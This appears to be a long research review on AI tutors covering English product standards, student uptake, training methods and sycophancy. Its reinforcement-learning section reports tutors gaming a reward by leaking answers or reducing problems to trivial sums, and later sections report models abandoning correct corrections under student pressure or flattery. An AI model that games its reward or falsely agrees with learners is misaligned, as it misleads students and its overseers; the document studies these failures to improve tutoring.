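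Under its current standards, the Department for Education expects products not to give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. They should start with hints or partial steps and add detail gradually. Before explaining anything, they should ask the student for some input, such as a first step or what she understands so far. They should show a full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt". If a product also has a mode that gives solutions more freely, such as a writing aid, the student should need a teacher's approval to switch to it, or at least face some obstacle. The department allows exceptions only in specific cases and names one, reviewing prior knowledge.

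Suppliers should also detect when a student asks the system to do her work for her, and report to teachers how often she asks and how much help she gets. The department's examples include clicking a button that reveals a solution, pasting text into an answer box, accepting an auto-completed answer longer than a few words, and choosing an option like "complete this for me".

For homework practice, most of this fits the evidence. A student who has just watched her teacher solve three equations at the board has already had her worked examples and now needs to solve some equations herself. Asking her for a first step takes little time, and the tutor can use her reply to decide what kind of help to give.

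The rule on worked examples is harder to defend. It treats a full solution to a similar problem the same way as a full solution to the student's own, although the first still leaves her own problem for her to solve. The only exception the department names is for reviewing prior knowledge, which is odd because complete examples seem to help most with new material and least with material students have already learned. One practical argument for it is that a quick reminder of something a student once mastered takes away little practice. But a child meeting simultaneous equations for the first time, at home, with nobody to explain them, needs an example more.

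Suppliers can get most of the benefit of worked examples within the rules by having the tutor leave the end of each one for the student to finish. For example, the tutor shows 4x + 9 = 33 solved down to 4x = 24 and asks for the last line. It leaves out the last two lines of the next example, and after that the student solves whole problems herself. The tutor never gives her a complete solution by default, and its help decreases gradually, as scaffolding requires.

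Suppliers will have to define a genuine attempt, because the department doesn't. If they count any typed answer, a student can get the solution by guessing "7?" and then "8?", but if they count only correct working, the weakest students will never see it. A sensible test is whether the reply reveals something about the student's thinking. "Do I take away the 3?" and "I don't get why you do the same thing to both sides" should both pass, although neither contains any correct algebra.

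Reports of offloading need similar care. A student may paste text because she did her working in another program, and a student who opens a worked example before a new topic may be studying in the most effective way available to her. A raw count groups both with students who paste in answers from a chatbot. Teachers would learn more if the report also showed how each student did on her next problem without help.

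### Students who don't take up the help

A tutor can follow all these rules and still have students who ignore its questions. Neagu and colleagues measured how often that happens in 9,490 tutoring chats from nine datasets. A language model, GPT-5-mini, rated from 1 to 5 how far each tutor guided the student instead of telling her the answer. It also rated the student's uptake, from −1 when she steered the conversation her own way to +1 when she followed the tutor's lead. Two people who checked a sample of the uptake scores agreed with 79% of them.

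| Real students in the chats | Tutor's guidance (1 to 5) | Student uptake (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| School students with human mathematics tutors | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| Khan Academy users, chats selected as good examples | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| University students, English-writing tutor | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| University students, science and engineering tutor | 2.86 | 0.30 |
| University students, coding chatbot with no instruction to guide | 1.67 | −0.02 |
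| University students, mathematics chatbot with no instruction to guide | 1.41 | −0.07 |

Developers often test tutors on benchmark conversations in which a model plays some or all of the students. In three such datasets, average uptake ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, about twice that of the two university tutors in the middle of the table. A tutor that does well with a cooperative simulated student may therefore do much worse with a real student who wants to finish.

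More guidance didn't reliably produce more uptake. Among the chatbots that developers had instructed to guide, the correlation between the two was 0.35, and it varied between datasets. The human tutors guided about as much as the science and engineering tutor, yet students followed the human tutors far more. Neagu and colleagues suggest that students feel some obligation to answer a person but can ignore a chatbot without seeming rude. That is plausible, but this comparison isn't enough to confirm it, because the human tutors also taught younger students and opened the conversation themselves, while students opened the chats with the bots.

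There is little evidence from schools. The only chats between real school-age students and a chatbot are from Khan Academy, and they were selected to show the tool working well. Children might be more obedient than undergraduates when a teacher is in the room and less obedient at home.

Low uptake isn't always bad. In one Khan Academy chat that Neagu and colleagues reproduce, the tutor asks a student to write down the quadratic formula, and the student asks whether factoring would work instead. The student scored −0.5 for that, though most teachers would be pleased. Researchers on help-seeking distinguish instrumental requests, which ask for just enough help to continue, from executive ones, which ask someone else to do the task. Both can show up as low uptake, and so can a request for the answer from a student who has been stuck for hours. A tutor that can see earlier attempts and time spent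 is more likely to tell these students apart than one that sees only the latest message.

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a reply that is correct but harmful. A student working on 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2, and the tutor replies that x is 5 and writes out the whole derivation. A better tutor would have her put 2 into the equation and see what she gets. That is surely right for a first attempt. If she had already tried three values and was close to tears, the derivation might be kinder and teach her more.

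### A procedure for choosing the reply

The evidence supports the main steps of this procedure better than its exact numbers, so developers should treat the numbers as starting points for a trial.

1. If the student isn't meant to be practising the thing she asks for, give it to her. A child who is turning a taxi fare into an equation shouldn't have to deduce what "tariff" means, and nobody can work out a notation by reasoning about it. If she asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix, answer at once.

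2. If she has finished the problem, tell her whether she is right. If she is, a full solution takes away no practice and may show her a shorter method. If she isn't, say so and ask her to check her answer in the original equation.

3. If she hasn't started, ask for one small thing, such as a first step or the part that confuses her. Accept "I don't know how to begin" as an honest reply if her record or the newness of the topic makes it believable.

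4. If she has made a mistake, give the smallest hint likely to get her to the next line. Base the next hint on what she writes in response.

5. If she can't begin, or the topic is new to her, show her a solution to a different problem. Ask her to explain one line of it or supply the last one, then return to her own problem.

6. If two hints and an example haven't worked, or she has spent about ten minutes on the same step, give her the full solution to her own problem. Ask why one of the steps works. Don't count the problem towards mastery, and set a similar one straight away and another a few days later.

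7. If she has had ten chances to practise a skill and still hasn't mastered it, stop setting it. Check the prerequisites, and tell her teacher what she has tried.

8. If her teacher has asked for full solutions, for instance so that the class can compare two methods, provide them for that task.

When a thirteen-year-old types "just tell me what x is", the tutor would first ask what she could do to both sides of the equation. If she answers "idk", it shows her most of the solution to 4x + 9 = 33 and asks for the last line. If she is still stuck after two hints on her own equation, it tells her that x is 5, shows the working, and gives her 5x − 4 = 26 to try alone. This should take about ten minutes. If she had already spent an hour on the worksheet, the tutor should skip most of these steps, show her the solution, and leave the next equation for tomorrow.

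## Training and instructing a language model to teach

After deciding how much help a tutor should give, a developer has to get a language model to give that much. The cheapest method is to write instructions. The others, roughly in order of increasing cost, are supplying solutions and common mistakes, fine-tuning on tutoring dialogues, training on people's preferences, and practice with simulated students. Instructions and supplied material change only the text the model works from. The last three methods change the model itself, which takes data, computing time and specialist staff, and the developer may have to repeat the work when a better base model comes out.

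### Writing the instructions

A system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the student. It could include, almost word for word, the eight-step procedure for choosing a reply. A teacher and an engineer can write one in a few days and change it in minutes.

Prompts alone can do much to make a strong model teach well. *StudentBench* (2026) built each of its tutors from two prompts, one for planning the lesson and writing problems and one for the live session, and gave the tutor the student's mistakes on a pre-test. Students preparing for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, gained as much from an hour with these tutors as from an hour with a human one. However, they weren't schoolchildren, and they took the final test straight after the session.

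Polygence, which sells human tutoring for student projects, had less success with prompting. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) describes how the company's staff spent months refining prompts for a tutor that ran on GPT-4 and later models. Each new rule dealt with only one situation. The staff couldn't get the tutor to reliably vary the number of questions it asked, or to stop writing long blocks of text. Polygence went on to train its own model, so it has an interest in concluding that prompting falls short, and the models it tried are now old.

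### Why a prompt wears off

A prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows. In the tests that *LearnLM* (2024) reports, Google's tutor averaged 174 words a turn. At that rate, a 400-word prompt makes up about 5% of the text after 40 replies. The rest includes every request for the answer and everything the tutor has written. Language models tend to continue the patterns in the text they are given, so a tutor that has twice given the answer when asked is probably more likely to do so again.

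*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 88 studies, cites a case in which developers told Spanish tutors to write at a learner's level, but the tutors drifted away from it over long conversations. A developer can reduce drift by starting a new conversation for each problem, with a short note of what the student has tried, and by repeating the main rules before each reply. Ordinary software should count the hints and attempts, so that the policy doesn't depend on the model's count.

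A model update can make a tutor's prompt work less well, because developers adjust prompts to suit one model's tendencies. An instruction to "be brief" may shorten a wordy model's replies but make its successor's curt. Updates are frequent. Google compared LearnLM with the leading models of October 2024, and new versions of all of them were out by the time it published the results that December. There is little direct evidence on how much an update changes a tutor's teaching. It is sensible to stay on a fixed version where the supplier allows it, and to rerun the same test conversations before switching.

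### Supplying solutions and common mistakes

GPT Tutor, the version that did no harm in the Turkish experiment, had the correct solution and teachers' notes in its prompt. With these, the model doesn't have to solve the problem while it teaches, and it can recognise a familiar error. For 3x + 7 = 22, a teacher might note that a student who answers 15 has forgotten to divide by 3. Current models rarely need help with school algebra, so notes on mistakes and on the method taught in class are probably more useful now than the answers.

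The main requirement is teachers' time, because someone has to prepare every problem. Chung and colleagues reduced that time for their Python course in Taipei. GPT-4o drafted problems and solutions from the course slides, a program checked that they were consistent, a second model repaired those that failed, and teaching assistants edited what was left.

The model may also fail to use the information it receives. Adak and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models adapted only weakly to information about students' errors and skills. A developer can check for this by changing the mistake in the notes and seeing whether the hint changes too. A tutor that is given the solution can also leak it more easily.

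### Fine-tuning on tutoring dialogues

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to write what the tutor wrote in each example. This requires a lot of data from real tutoring, which few developers have. Polygence had more than 100,000 hours of it and removed personal details before training. In tests with simulated students, its fine-tuned tutor doubled the time that students spent talking and increased the number of turns in a conversation by 50%. Google tried paying adults to impersonate students instead, but Perczel and colleagues report that the data were too noisy for training.

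A model trained this way can pick up a tutor's manner but get worse at the subject. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on tutoring conversations that other models had judged acceptable. It got better at locating students' mistakes, but its own score fell from 86.8% to 79.5% on a set of school word problems and from 75.4% to 66.0% on harder problems. This matters because a tutor that asks good questions also needs to tell whether the replies are right. The model also gave away the solution in 36.0% of conversations, up from 29.3% before fine-tuning.

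### Preference training and LearnLM

In preference training, teachers can rate which reply teaches better instead of which one they like. This teaches the model finer distinctions than a written rule can express, but it takes many hours of the teachers' time. Like other raters, teachers judge the reply and not what a child learned from it.

Google's LearnLM shows how a company can build educators' views into training. Google first asked schools, education companies and others what they needed. It concluded that a tutor's ideal behaviour was "prohibitively difficult to define", because good teaching in one setting may be wrong in another. So it trained its Gemini model to follow whatever teaching instructions a teacher or developer supplies, even when a student tries to get round them.

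Each training conversation began with an instruction describing the teaching in that conversation. When these instructions were vague, the model learned to ignore them. Raters then marked replies for how closely they followed the instruction, and Google trained a reward model on those marks. This stage improved the model much more than fine-tuning did. Google also mixed the teaching data into Gemini's general training so that the model would keep its other skills.

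To test the result, educators played students in 49 scenarios, and other educators compared the transcripts. Their average preference for LearnLM was 31% over GPT-4o and 13% over the version of Gemini Google started from. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), educators were also enthusiastic about a later Gemini model, and one called it "basically perfect". Adults playing fourteen-year-olds may not struggle the way real ones do, so the British classroom trial is better evidence.

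A funder who chooses a model like this still has to decide what instructions to give it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) also point out, in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, that training in teaching methods does not guarantee that the tutor will stand by a correction when a student insists she is right.

### Reinforcement learning with a simulated student

In reinforcement learning, the tutor tries many replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used it on a small tutor model, Qwen2.5-7B, with another small model, Llama 3.1, as the student. Their method works like this:

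1. Pick one of 10,000 mathematics problems that the student model solves alone between 1% and 60% of the time.
2. Have the tutor and student hold eight separate conversations about it, of up to 16 turns each.
3. After each conversation, have the student model answer the problem several times. The share of correct answers is r_sol.
4. Have a judge model check the conversation for leaked answers and for helpfulness, twice each. If it passes every check, r_ped is 1. Otherwise r_ped is 0.
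5. Make the tutor's replies more likely if their conversation scored above the average of the eight, and less likely if it scored below.

The reward for a conversation is

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)λ.

An accepted conversation therefore earns the student's solve rate, and a rejected one earns the solve rate minus λ. Suppose the student model is right 90% of the time after the tutor tells it the answer, and 50% of the time after good hints. With λ = 0.3, telling earns 0.6 and hinting earns 0.5, so the tutor learns to give the answer. With λ = 0.5, telling earns 0.4, so the tutor learns to hint. The weight λ is how much immediate success the developer will give up for an acceptable conversation.

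| Tutor | Gain in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Same model, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Same model, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Same model, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with a tutoring prompt | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With λ = 1.5, training improved the small model on both measures. One of the reinforcement-learning versions also kept nearly all of its mathematical ability, scoring 86.1% on the word problems. LearnLM rarely gave away answers but didn't help the simulated student much, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it may be too strict about leaks.

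When the penalty λ was low, the tutor found shortcuts, such as asking "2+3=?" so that only a trivial sum remained. Once λ is above 1, no rejected conversation can earn a higher reward than an accepted one, so the leaks that remain at λ = 1.5 are probably ones the training judge missed or training had not yet removed. A judge from a different model family counted the leaks in the table.

Newer methods reward more than two qualities. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored conversations on eight, including accuracy, cognitive load and emotional support, and rescaled each score so that none would dominate. Training raised a mid-sized model's average from 69.1 to 84.2 out of 100. Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.4 with only a prompt to teach by asking questions. The grader was another Gemini model, which may have inflated that score, but many developers would probably gain more from a better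 base model than from reinforcement learning on a weaker one.

### How a simulated student can mislead

Llama 3.1 doesn't learn anything in this procedure because its weights stay fixed. It answers the problem with the whole conversation still in its context, so r_sol is closer to an open-book practice score than to an unaided test score. The tutor can raise r_sol with any wording that helps Llama, whether or not a child would understand it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single simulated student, with no real students and no delayed test.

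Simulated students also behave unlike children. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared them with real middle-school students in online mathematics tutoring. Models prompted to act as students gave too many correct answers. When the real student made a mistake, these models made the same one only 1% to 3% of the time, unless they were given a summary of what the student was going to do. Fine-tuning on real dialogues raised this to between 5% and 8%. One prompted model averaged 11 words a turn, compared with four for real students. A tutor trained with such simulated students gets far more practice with articulate children who are nearly right than with children who give short replies such as "idk".

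It isn't clear how much a better simulator would help. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained chess tutors and had competitive players check their advice for misleading errors. Advice from the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as its student passed 71.6% of the time, compared with 75.7% for a tutor without reinforcement learning, a difference of about three ratings out of 74. Advice from a tutor trained with a simulator built from real players' games passed 90.5% of the time. But that tutor's reward also included a penalty for misdescribing the board, so the improvement can't all be credited to the simulator.

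Yang and colleagues also built simulators for mathematics, which moved to the right answer after guidance 92% of the time. They count this as a strength, because a simulator that doesn't respond to guidance can't show whether the guidance was good. But they compared the simulators' replies with the correct answer, not with what the real student did next. The simulators may therefore be easier to teach than real children, which would make poor hints look effective.

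The judge is another proxy. *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) cites findings that model judges become much less accurate as interactions get longer, and that reward errors do the most harm among the highest scores. Training pushes the tutor towards those high-scoring conversations.

### Choosing the next problem

Chung and colleagues, who first posted their results in March 2026, applied reinforcement learning to the choice of practice problems and did not change the chatbot. Their system describes each student with three numbers: how well she starts, how good she could get on the topic, and how fast she learns. It begins with a range of guesses for these numbers, based on a survey and an earlier pilot. After each problem, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit her attempts and her chat. It then simulates many sequences of easier and harder problems and sets the first problem from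 the sequence with the best predicted result. It plans again once she has done that problem.

The trial randomly assigned individual students to this system or to a fixed sequence from easy to hard. It enrolled 1,047 students in ten Taipei high schools, but the analysis covers only 770 because it excludes students for dropping out, suspected cheating and other reasons. The gain on the written exam was 0.15 SD, with a margin of error from about 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

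All the students had volunteered for an optional course whose certificate could help them get into university. The Hechinger Report notes that many were highly motivated and had highly educated parents, and that the system might not work as well for students who are behind and less motivated. It also reports that the adaptive group practised for about an hour per module, while the others practised for half an hour or less. Both groups finished about the same number of problems, so the adaptive group spent the extra time working harder on each one. Over ten modules, that comes to at least five more hours, which a funder should count against the limit on students' time. Still, this trial measured unaided performance after five months, which is much better evidence than a simulated student's score.

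### Training on real results

None of these tutors was trained directly on real students' later test scores. *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) updated a tutor daily on conversations with Dutch high-school students, but the reward was a language model's rating of 14 features of the conversation. A small model chose among 20 teaching prompts according to the subject and topic. In simulation, this system scored 0.694, against 0.647 for the company's existing prompt. With 359 real students, it scored 0.565 against 0.569. A version that chose its prompts with some randomness led more students to go on to practice exercises, 28.1% against 19.6%, but that difference could be due to chance.

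Test scores make a poor training signal because they are slow and scarce. Each student produces one score after hundreds of replies, and nobody can tell which replies affected it. Comparing two versions of a tutor takes about 3,100 students for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Dinucu-Jianu's method, by contrast, uses 80,000 simulated conversations for one pass through its problems. Few studies test learning even as a final check. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues surveyed, ten measured learning in real students, and only one tested transfer or delayed retention.

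A developer can still use students' test results to choose between a few finished tutors. One might be a current model with a good prompt and teachers' notes, another the same model with adaptive problems, and a third a specially trained model. The developer would assign each tutor to a random group of students, then give all the students the same test some weeks later, without any help. If students learn least from the tutor the judge model rated highest, the developer should fix the judge before using it to train anything else.

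## Correcting students who want the tutor to agree

A tutor can choose the right hint and then take it back when the student objects. Suppose our thirteen-year-old turns 3x + 7 = 22 into 3x = 29, and the tutor asks her to check what happened to the 7. She replies that, according to her notes, she should add. If the tutor then agrees with her, it is giving way, which means dropping a justified correction because the student wants it dropped. This differs from a plain factual error, which the tutor would make with any student, usually because it can't do the problem. A model that is better at algebra will make fewer factual errors, but it may give way just as often.

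A model can also be sycophantic before any argument, by leaning towards a wrong answer that a student mentions in her question. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured both this behaviour and backing down when a user objects, in 13 models from five families, saved at different stages of training. Every base model, which had only learned to predict text, leaned towards claims in the prompt. Base models seldom dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every model with later training sometimes did. The later training therefore seems to add the tendency to back down, so developers have to test for the two behaviours separately.

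### Why students rarely notice

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that a user who doubts a correct answer is the one least able to see that the model is wrong to retract it. Our student defends 3x = 29 because she can't see why it is a mistake. Learners also miss ordinary chatbot errors, which Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, attribute to too much trust, mental overload and a preference for short-term gains. False agreement is probably even harder to catch, because it matches what the student already believes. She may also take it for a second opinion. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) warns that students can defer to feedback without realising that it depends on their own earlier answers.

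A calculation with invented numbers shows which students lose most from an agreeable tutor. Suppose a firm tutor and an agreeable tutor both confirm 95% of the right answers that students bring to them. The firm tutor also confirms 5% of the wrong answers, and the agreeable tutor confirms 40%. The table gives the chance that a confirmed answer is right.

| Share of the student's answers that are right | Firm tutor | Agreeable tutor |
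|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 96% |
| 60% | 97% | 78% |
| 30% | 89% | 50% |

The strong student can trust either tutor, but for the weakest student, a "yes" from the agreeable tutor is no more reliable than a coin toss, and she has no way of knowing that.

A little experimental evidence suggests that students learn more slowly when a tutor agrees with them too readily. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot. They corrected some mistaken beliefs with the less sycophantic one but showed no clear improvement with the other. The study was small, and a clear gain with one chatbot but not the other doesn't prove that the two differ in their effects.

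### When a student mentions an answer

*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025), an early measurement in an educational setting, tested five OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each model answered every question once without a hint and four more times after a student's remark. The student either suggested one option ("Is it B?") or was torn between two, and the options she mentioned were sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

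The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, got 68% of the questions right when the student didn't mention an answer. Its accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when she mentioned only wrong ones. Two students with the same question could therefore have an 83% and a 53% chance of a correct reply, depending on what they already believed. For the larger GPT-4o, the gap was about 8 points instead of 30. GPT-4.1 is newer than GPT-4o but was more likely to switch to an option the student had mentioned, doing so 6.2% of the time compared with 4.4%.

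The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't work through the question first. The student never argued, so the study measured how far the models leaned towards a suggestion but didn't test whether they would give way under pressure. All five models are also now old. But the difference between large and small models still matters to a funder, because small models are cheap and a supplier serving a million children will be tempted to use one.

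### Three kinds of pressure

Kasneci and Kasneci tested what happens when the student does argue. One language model drafted 360 common misconceptions, 60 each in mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science, and another checked them. In each test a scripted student stated the misconception, the tutor replied, the student pushed back, and the tutor gave a second reply, which was the only one that counted.

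The student pushed back in one of three ways: with jargon from a more advanced setting, by appealing to her notes, or by pleading not to be told she was wrong. She also stated the misconception with one of three levels of confidence, from "Maybe I'm wrong, but I think" to "I'm pretty sure", so each misconception had nine versions. In their main test, Kasneci and Kasneci ran 252 of the misconceptions on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and got 4,529 usable replies.

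| Pressure | A reply that gave way | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced jargon | A student who says x² = 9 has only the solution 3 mentions complex analysis, and the tutor agrees | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appeal to notes | A student's notes say a minimum wage has no effect on employment, and the tutor calls that correct for her course | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea | A student who thinks cells don't use oxygen to get energy from food says she feels dumb, and the tutor apologises and finds her right "in a general sense" | 18.1% | 8.9% |

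Overall, 14.1% of the replies were sycophantic. The two models had almost the same rate despite their different weaknesses, so a developer who saw only that rate wouldn't know whether to improve how a model responds to jargon or to pleas. The student's confidence made little difference to GPT-5.2. Claude gave in to jargon 27.0% of the time when the student had been tentative, but only 12.3% and 14.3% of the time at the two higher levels of confidence. This is bad for a tutor, because a hesitant student is presumably the easiest to correct.

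The same two models also judged the replies and disagreed on 11.7% of them. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies. Kasneci and Kasneci read all 530 disputed replies and classed 520 as sycophantic, so about four-fifths of the failures depend on their judgment. They also read a sample of 98 replies that both models had passed and classed 10 as sycophantic, which suggests that the true rate of sycophancy is above 20% by their standard. Because they argue for treating sycophancy as a safety failure, it would be worth having people with no stake in that argument read the same replies.

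The design keeps the misconception fixed and changes only the student's confidence and the kind of pressure, so it is better suited to comparing pressures than to showing that pressure caused the failures. Some of the 14.1% may be ordinary errors, because the study didn't test a student who simply asked the tutor to explain again, and nobody scored the first reply. Some of the misconceptions are also debatable. For example, economists disagree about how much minimum wages reduce employment, so a tutor that acknowledges this is not flattering the student.

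The test also doesn't show how often tutors falsely agree with real children or how this affects them. The students in the test were scripts that each pushed back once, and no child took a test afterwards. If a real student pushed back once a week for a 36-week school year, a 14% rate would mean about five false agreements.

### Longer conversations and newer models

*Educational Sycophancy in Multi-Turn Student Interactions with Large Language Models* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, is closer to what happens in schools. It tested eleven models on simulated conversations about school mathematics, built partly from real students' reasoning. Models were especially likely to abandon a correct answer when the simulated student appealed to authority, and least likely to do so when the student gave reasons for disagreeing.

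The thesis also found that models were most vulnerable to sycophancy when a student doubted her own correct reasoning, and that they then diagnosed misconceptions she didn't have. An anxious student who asks "I did this wrong, didn't I?" may be told that she did, even when her work is right. A check for excessive praise would miss this kind of sycophancy.

In *The Yes-Bot Problem*, Mishra (2025) objects to tests of single exchanges because a student who gets false agreement then builds on it. Pressure can also accumulate over several exchanges. In *SPINE* (2026), every model abandoned correct positions more often as the conversation went on, although GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 did so less than the other commercial models. The models were better at resisting unethical requests than false claims.

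Newer models seem to stand firm more often. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, sent the same scripted messages to 60 models. In one script, a mathematics teacher insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and grows contemptuous. In another, a parent insists that water boils at 100 degrees everywhere and has told a child that the teacher is wrong. Models with greater general capability gave way less often, with a rank correlation of −0.64 in the first set of scripts and −0.69 in the second. But only these two of the nine scripts are about facts. In the script where models gave way most, a nursing student wants to drop out and asks the model to be happy for her. Many models warned her twice and then apologised for the warnings, which some people would consider polite.

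In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, talk with simulated users who kept pressing them. The models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply. These figures aren't comparable with the 14.1%, because Pulipaka and colleagues favoured scenarios in which one of the eight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had already failed, and also counted undeserved praise. The conversations covered everyday topics such as work and family, and failures were least common in science and technology. A school should therefore run its own test on schoolwork, using conversations of several turns.

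### Objections

Kasneci and Kasneci argue that agreeable tutors are a safety problem. Students trust a tutor and seldom check it, they say, so a tutor that repeatedly backs down from corrections can entrench false beliefs just when a student needs correcting. They don't claim that every wrong reply is dangerous. They are responding to people who see agreeableness as a quality problem and think that calling it a safety problem weakens the word "safety".

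Governments have started to treat sycophancy as a matter of safety. In December 2025 a group of American state Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 technology companies, demanding that they test for harmful sycophantic output before release and recall products that they can't fix. They were responding to cases of suicide, psychosis and the grooming of children, which are much more severe than a tutor agreeing with a wrong line of algebra. But that difference matters less than whether a supplier may accept false agreement in exchange for something else, such as higher satisfaction. A funder can rule that out by counting false agreement as dishonesty and setting a limit on it, whether or not it calls the problem one of safety.

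A tutor can defer to the classroom on conventions and simplifications and still correct mathematical errors. If a class counts zero as a natural number, or writes its working in a certain layout, the tutor should do the same, since teachers can legitimately set such rules. Teachers also simplify, and a ten-year-old whose notes give water's boiling point as 100 degrees doesn't need a correction about altitude unless she asks. But 3x = 29 doesn't follow from 3x + 7 = 22, even if that step is in a student's notes, and she may have copied them wrongly. If her notes still seem to conflict with the mathematics, the tutor can suggest that she show her teacher the page.

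The most serious objection is that correction can discourage students. Kluger and DeNisi reviewed decades of experiments in 1996 and found that feedback improved performance on average, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse. Whether the feedback was positive or negative didn't explain the difference. Feedback tended to work less well when it drew people's attention to themselves and away from the task. This is a reason to avoid both "you're being careless" and "you're so clever", so it doesn't support replacing correction with praise.

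A tutor that agrees too readily may also harm how students get along with each other. A third-grade teacher in Queens told Education Week (2026) that students who turn to chatbots for emotional support become less willing to sort out problems with each other. That is one teacher's impression, but it is a reason not to assume that agreeing with a student is kind.

### Praise, correction and three replies

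England's product standards bar sycophancy and flattery in their section on manipulation, giving the example "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!" The Department for Education also bars unjustified confidence and the use of guilt or fear to motivate students, so a supplier can't comply by making its tutor stern. The standards don't define flattery or set a limit on it. A workable test is whether the same praise could follow a wrong answer. "Great job!" fails because it could. The tutor could instead say "You divided both sides by 3, which keeps the equation balanced", which fits only a correct answer and tells the student what to do again.

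A correction should be just as specific. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) notes that a generic explanation leaves the student to work out which parts apply to her, which novices may not be able to do. But a correction shouldn't list every error. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) recommends addressing the most basic conceptual error and sometimes leaving the others alone. It also recommends that the system indicate when it can't determine whether a solution is right.

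Return to the student who has written 3x = 29. The tutor has asked her to check the 7, and she answers, "My notes say to add. Please don't tell me I'm wrong again." The tutor could reply in any of these ways:

| Version | The tutor's reply |
|---|---|
| Capitulating | You're right, adding is a great way to do it! So 3x = 29. Now divide by 3. |
| Harsh | No. Either your notes are wrong or you copied them badly. You subtract 7. This is basic algebra. |
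| Kind but correct | It's frustrating to get stuck on the same step. Adding 7 works for 3x − 7 = 22, so your notes may be about an equation like that. It doesn't work here, because this equation already has 7 added. What could you do to both sides to remove it? |

The harsh reply gets the algebra right, but it turns her attention to her own failings, guesses at what is in her notes, and does the step for her. The kind reply mentions her frustration once and explains how her notes and the correction could both be right. It still says plainly that adding doesn't work and leaves the step to her. It also avoids phrases like "I'm sorry", because the English standards discourage products from referring to themselves as "I".

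If she still disagrees, the tutor can ask her to finish solving the equation her way and put her answer back into the original. Her method gives x = 29/3, which makes the left side 36 instead of 22. She can then see the mistake without having to take the tutor's word over her notes.

### Remedies and their side effects

A prompt can tell the tutor not to give way, but the wording matters a great deal. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell in all eight, but the replies became colder. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of conversations with sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while the share with coldness, meaning that the model ignored or distorted what the user had said about feelings or circumstances, rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A longer prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth left sycophancy at 24.9% and coldness at about 1%. Pulipaka and colleagues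 had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. A prompt between these two is probably best for a tutor, since children need to hear the correction and also to keep using the tutor.

Training is less dependable so far. Pulipaka and colleagues report that no training-stage fix is yet established, and that even carefully filtered data can produce a sycophantic model. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* looked for a pattern of activity inside models that accompanies backing down, which a developer might monitor or remove. It found a usable pattern only above a certain model size. The largest of the eight models it tested had 14 billion parameters, so schools can't yet ask suppliers for this.

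Ordinary software can help reduce the leaning toward students' opinions that Arvin measured. The developer can have the model solve the problem, or look up the teacher's solution, before it sees what the student thinks. A calculator program can check whether a line of her working follows from the one before. The tutor then starts from a judgement that her opinion couldn't have influenced.

The tutor should be allowed to change its mind when a student disagrees. Suppose its corrections are right 97% of the time, and students object to 10% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The tutor will then be wrong in about 16% of the disputes, although only 3% of its corrections are wrong. An objection is therefore a good reason to check the work again. The tutor should change its answer if the new check or the student's argument reveals a mistake, but not because the student repeats the objection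 or is upset.

A tutor that is too firm will also reject good work that looks unfamiliar. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a model gave feedback on statistics exams. Some questions supplied a value for students who hadn't managed the previous part, but in several cases the model overlooked this and marked students wrong for using it. Nobody had pressured the model, which treated one route as the only correct one.

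Newer models may be better at this. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, no model refused to change its position when the user produced good evidence, even with the strict accuracy prompt. But those users set out their evidence clearly. A child with an unusual method often can't explain why it works, so the tutor has to work out why itself.

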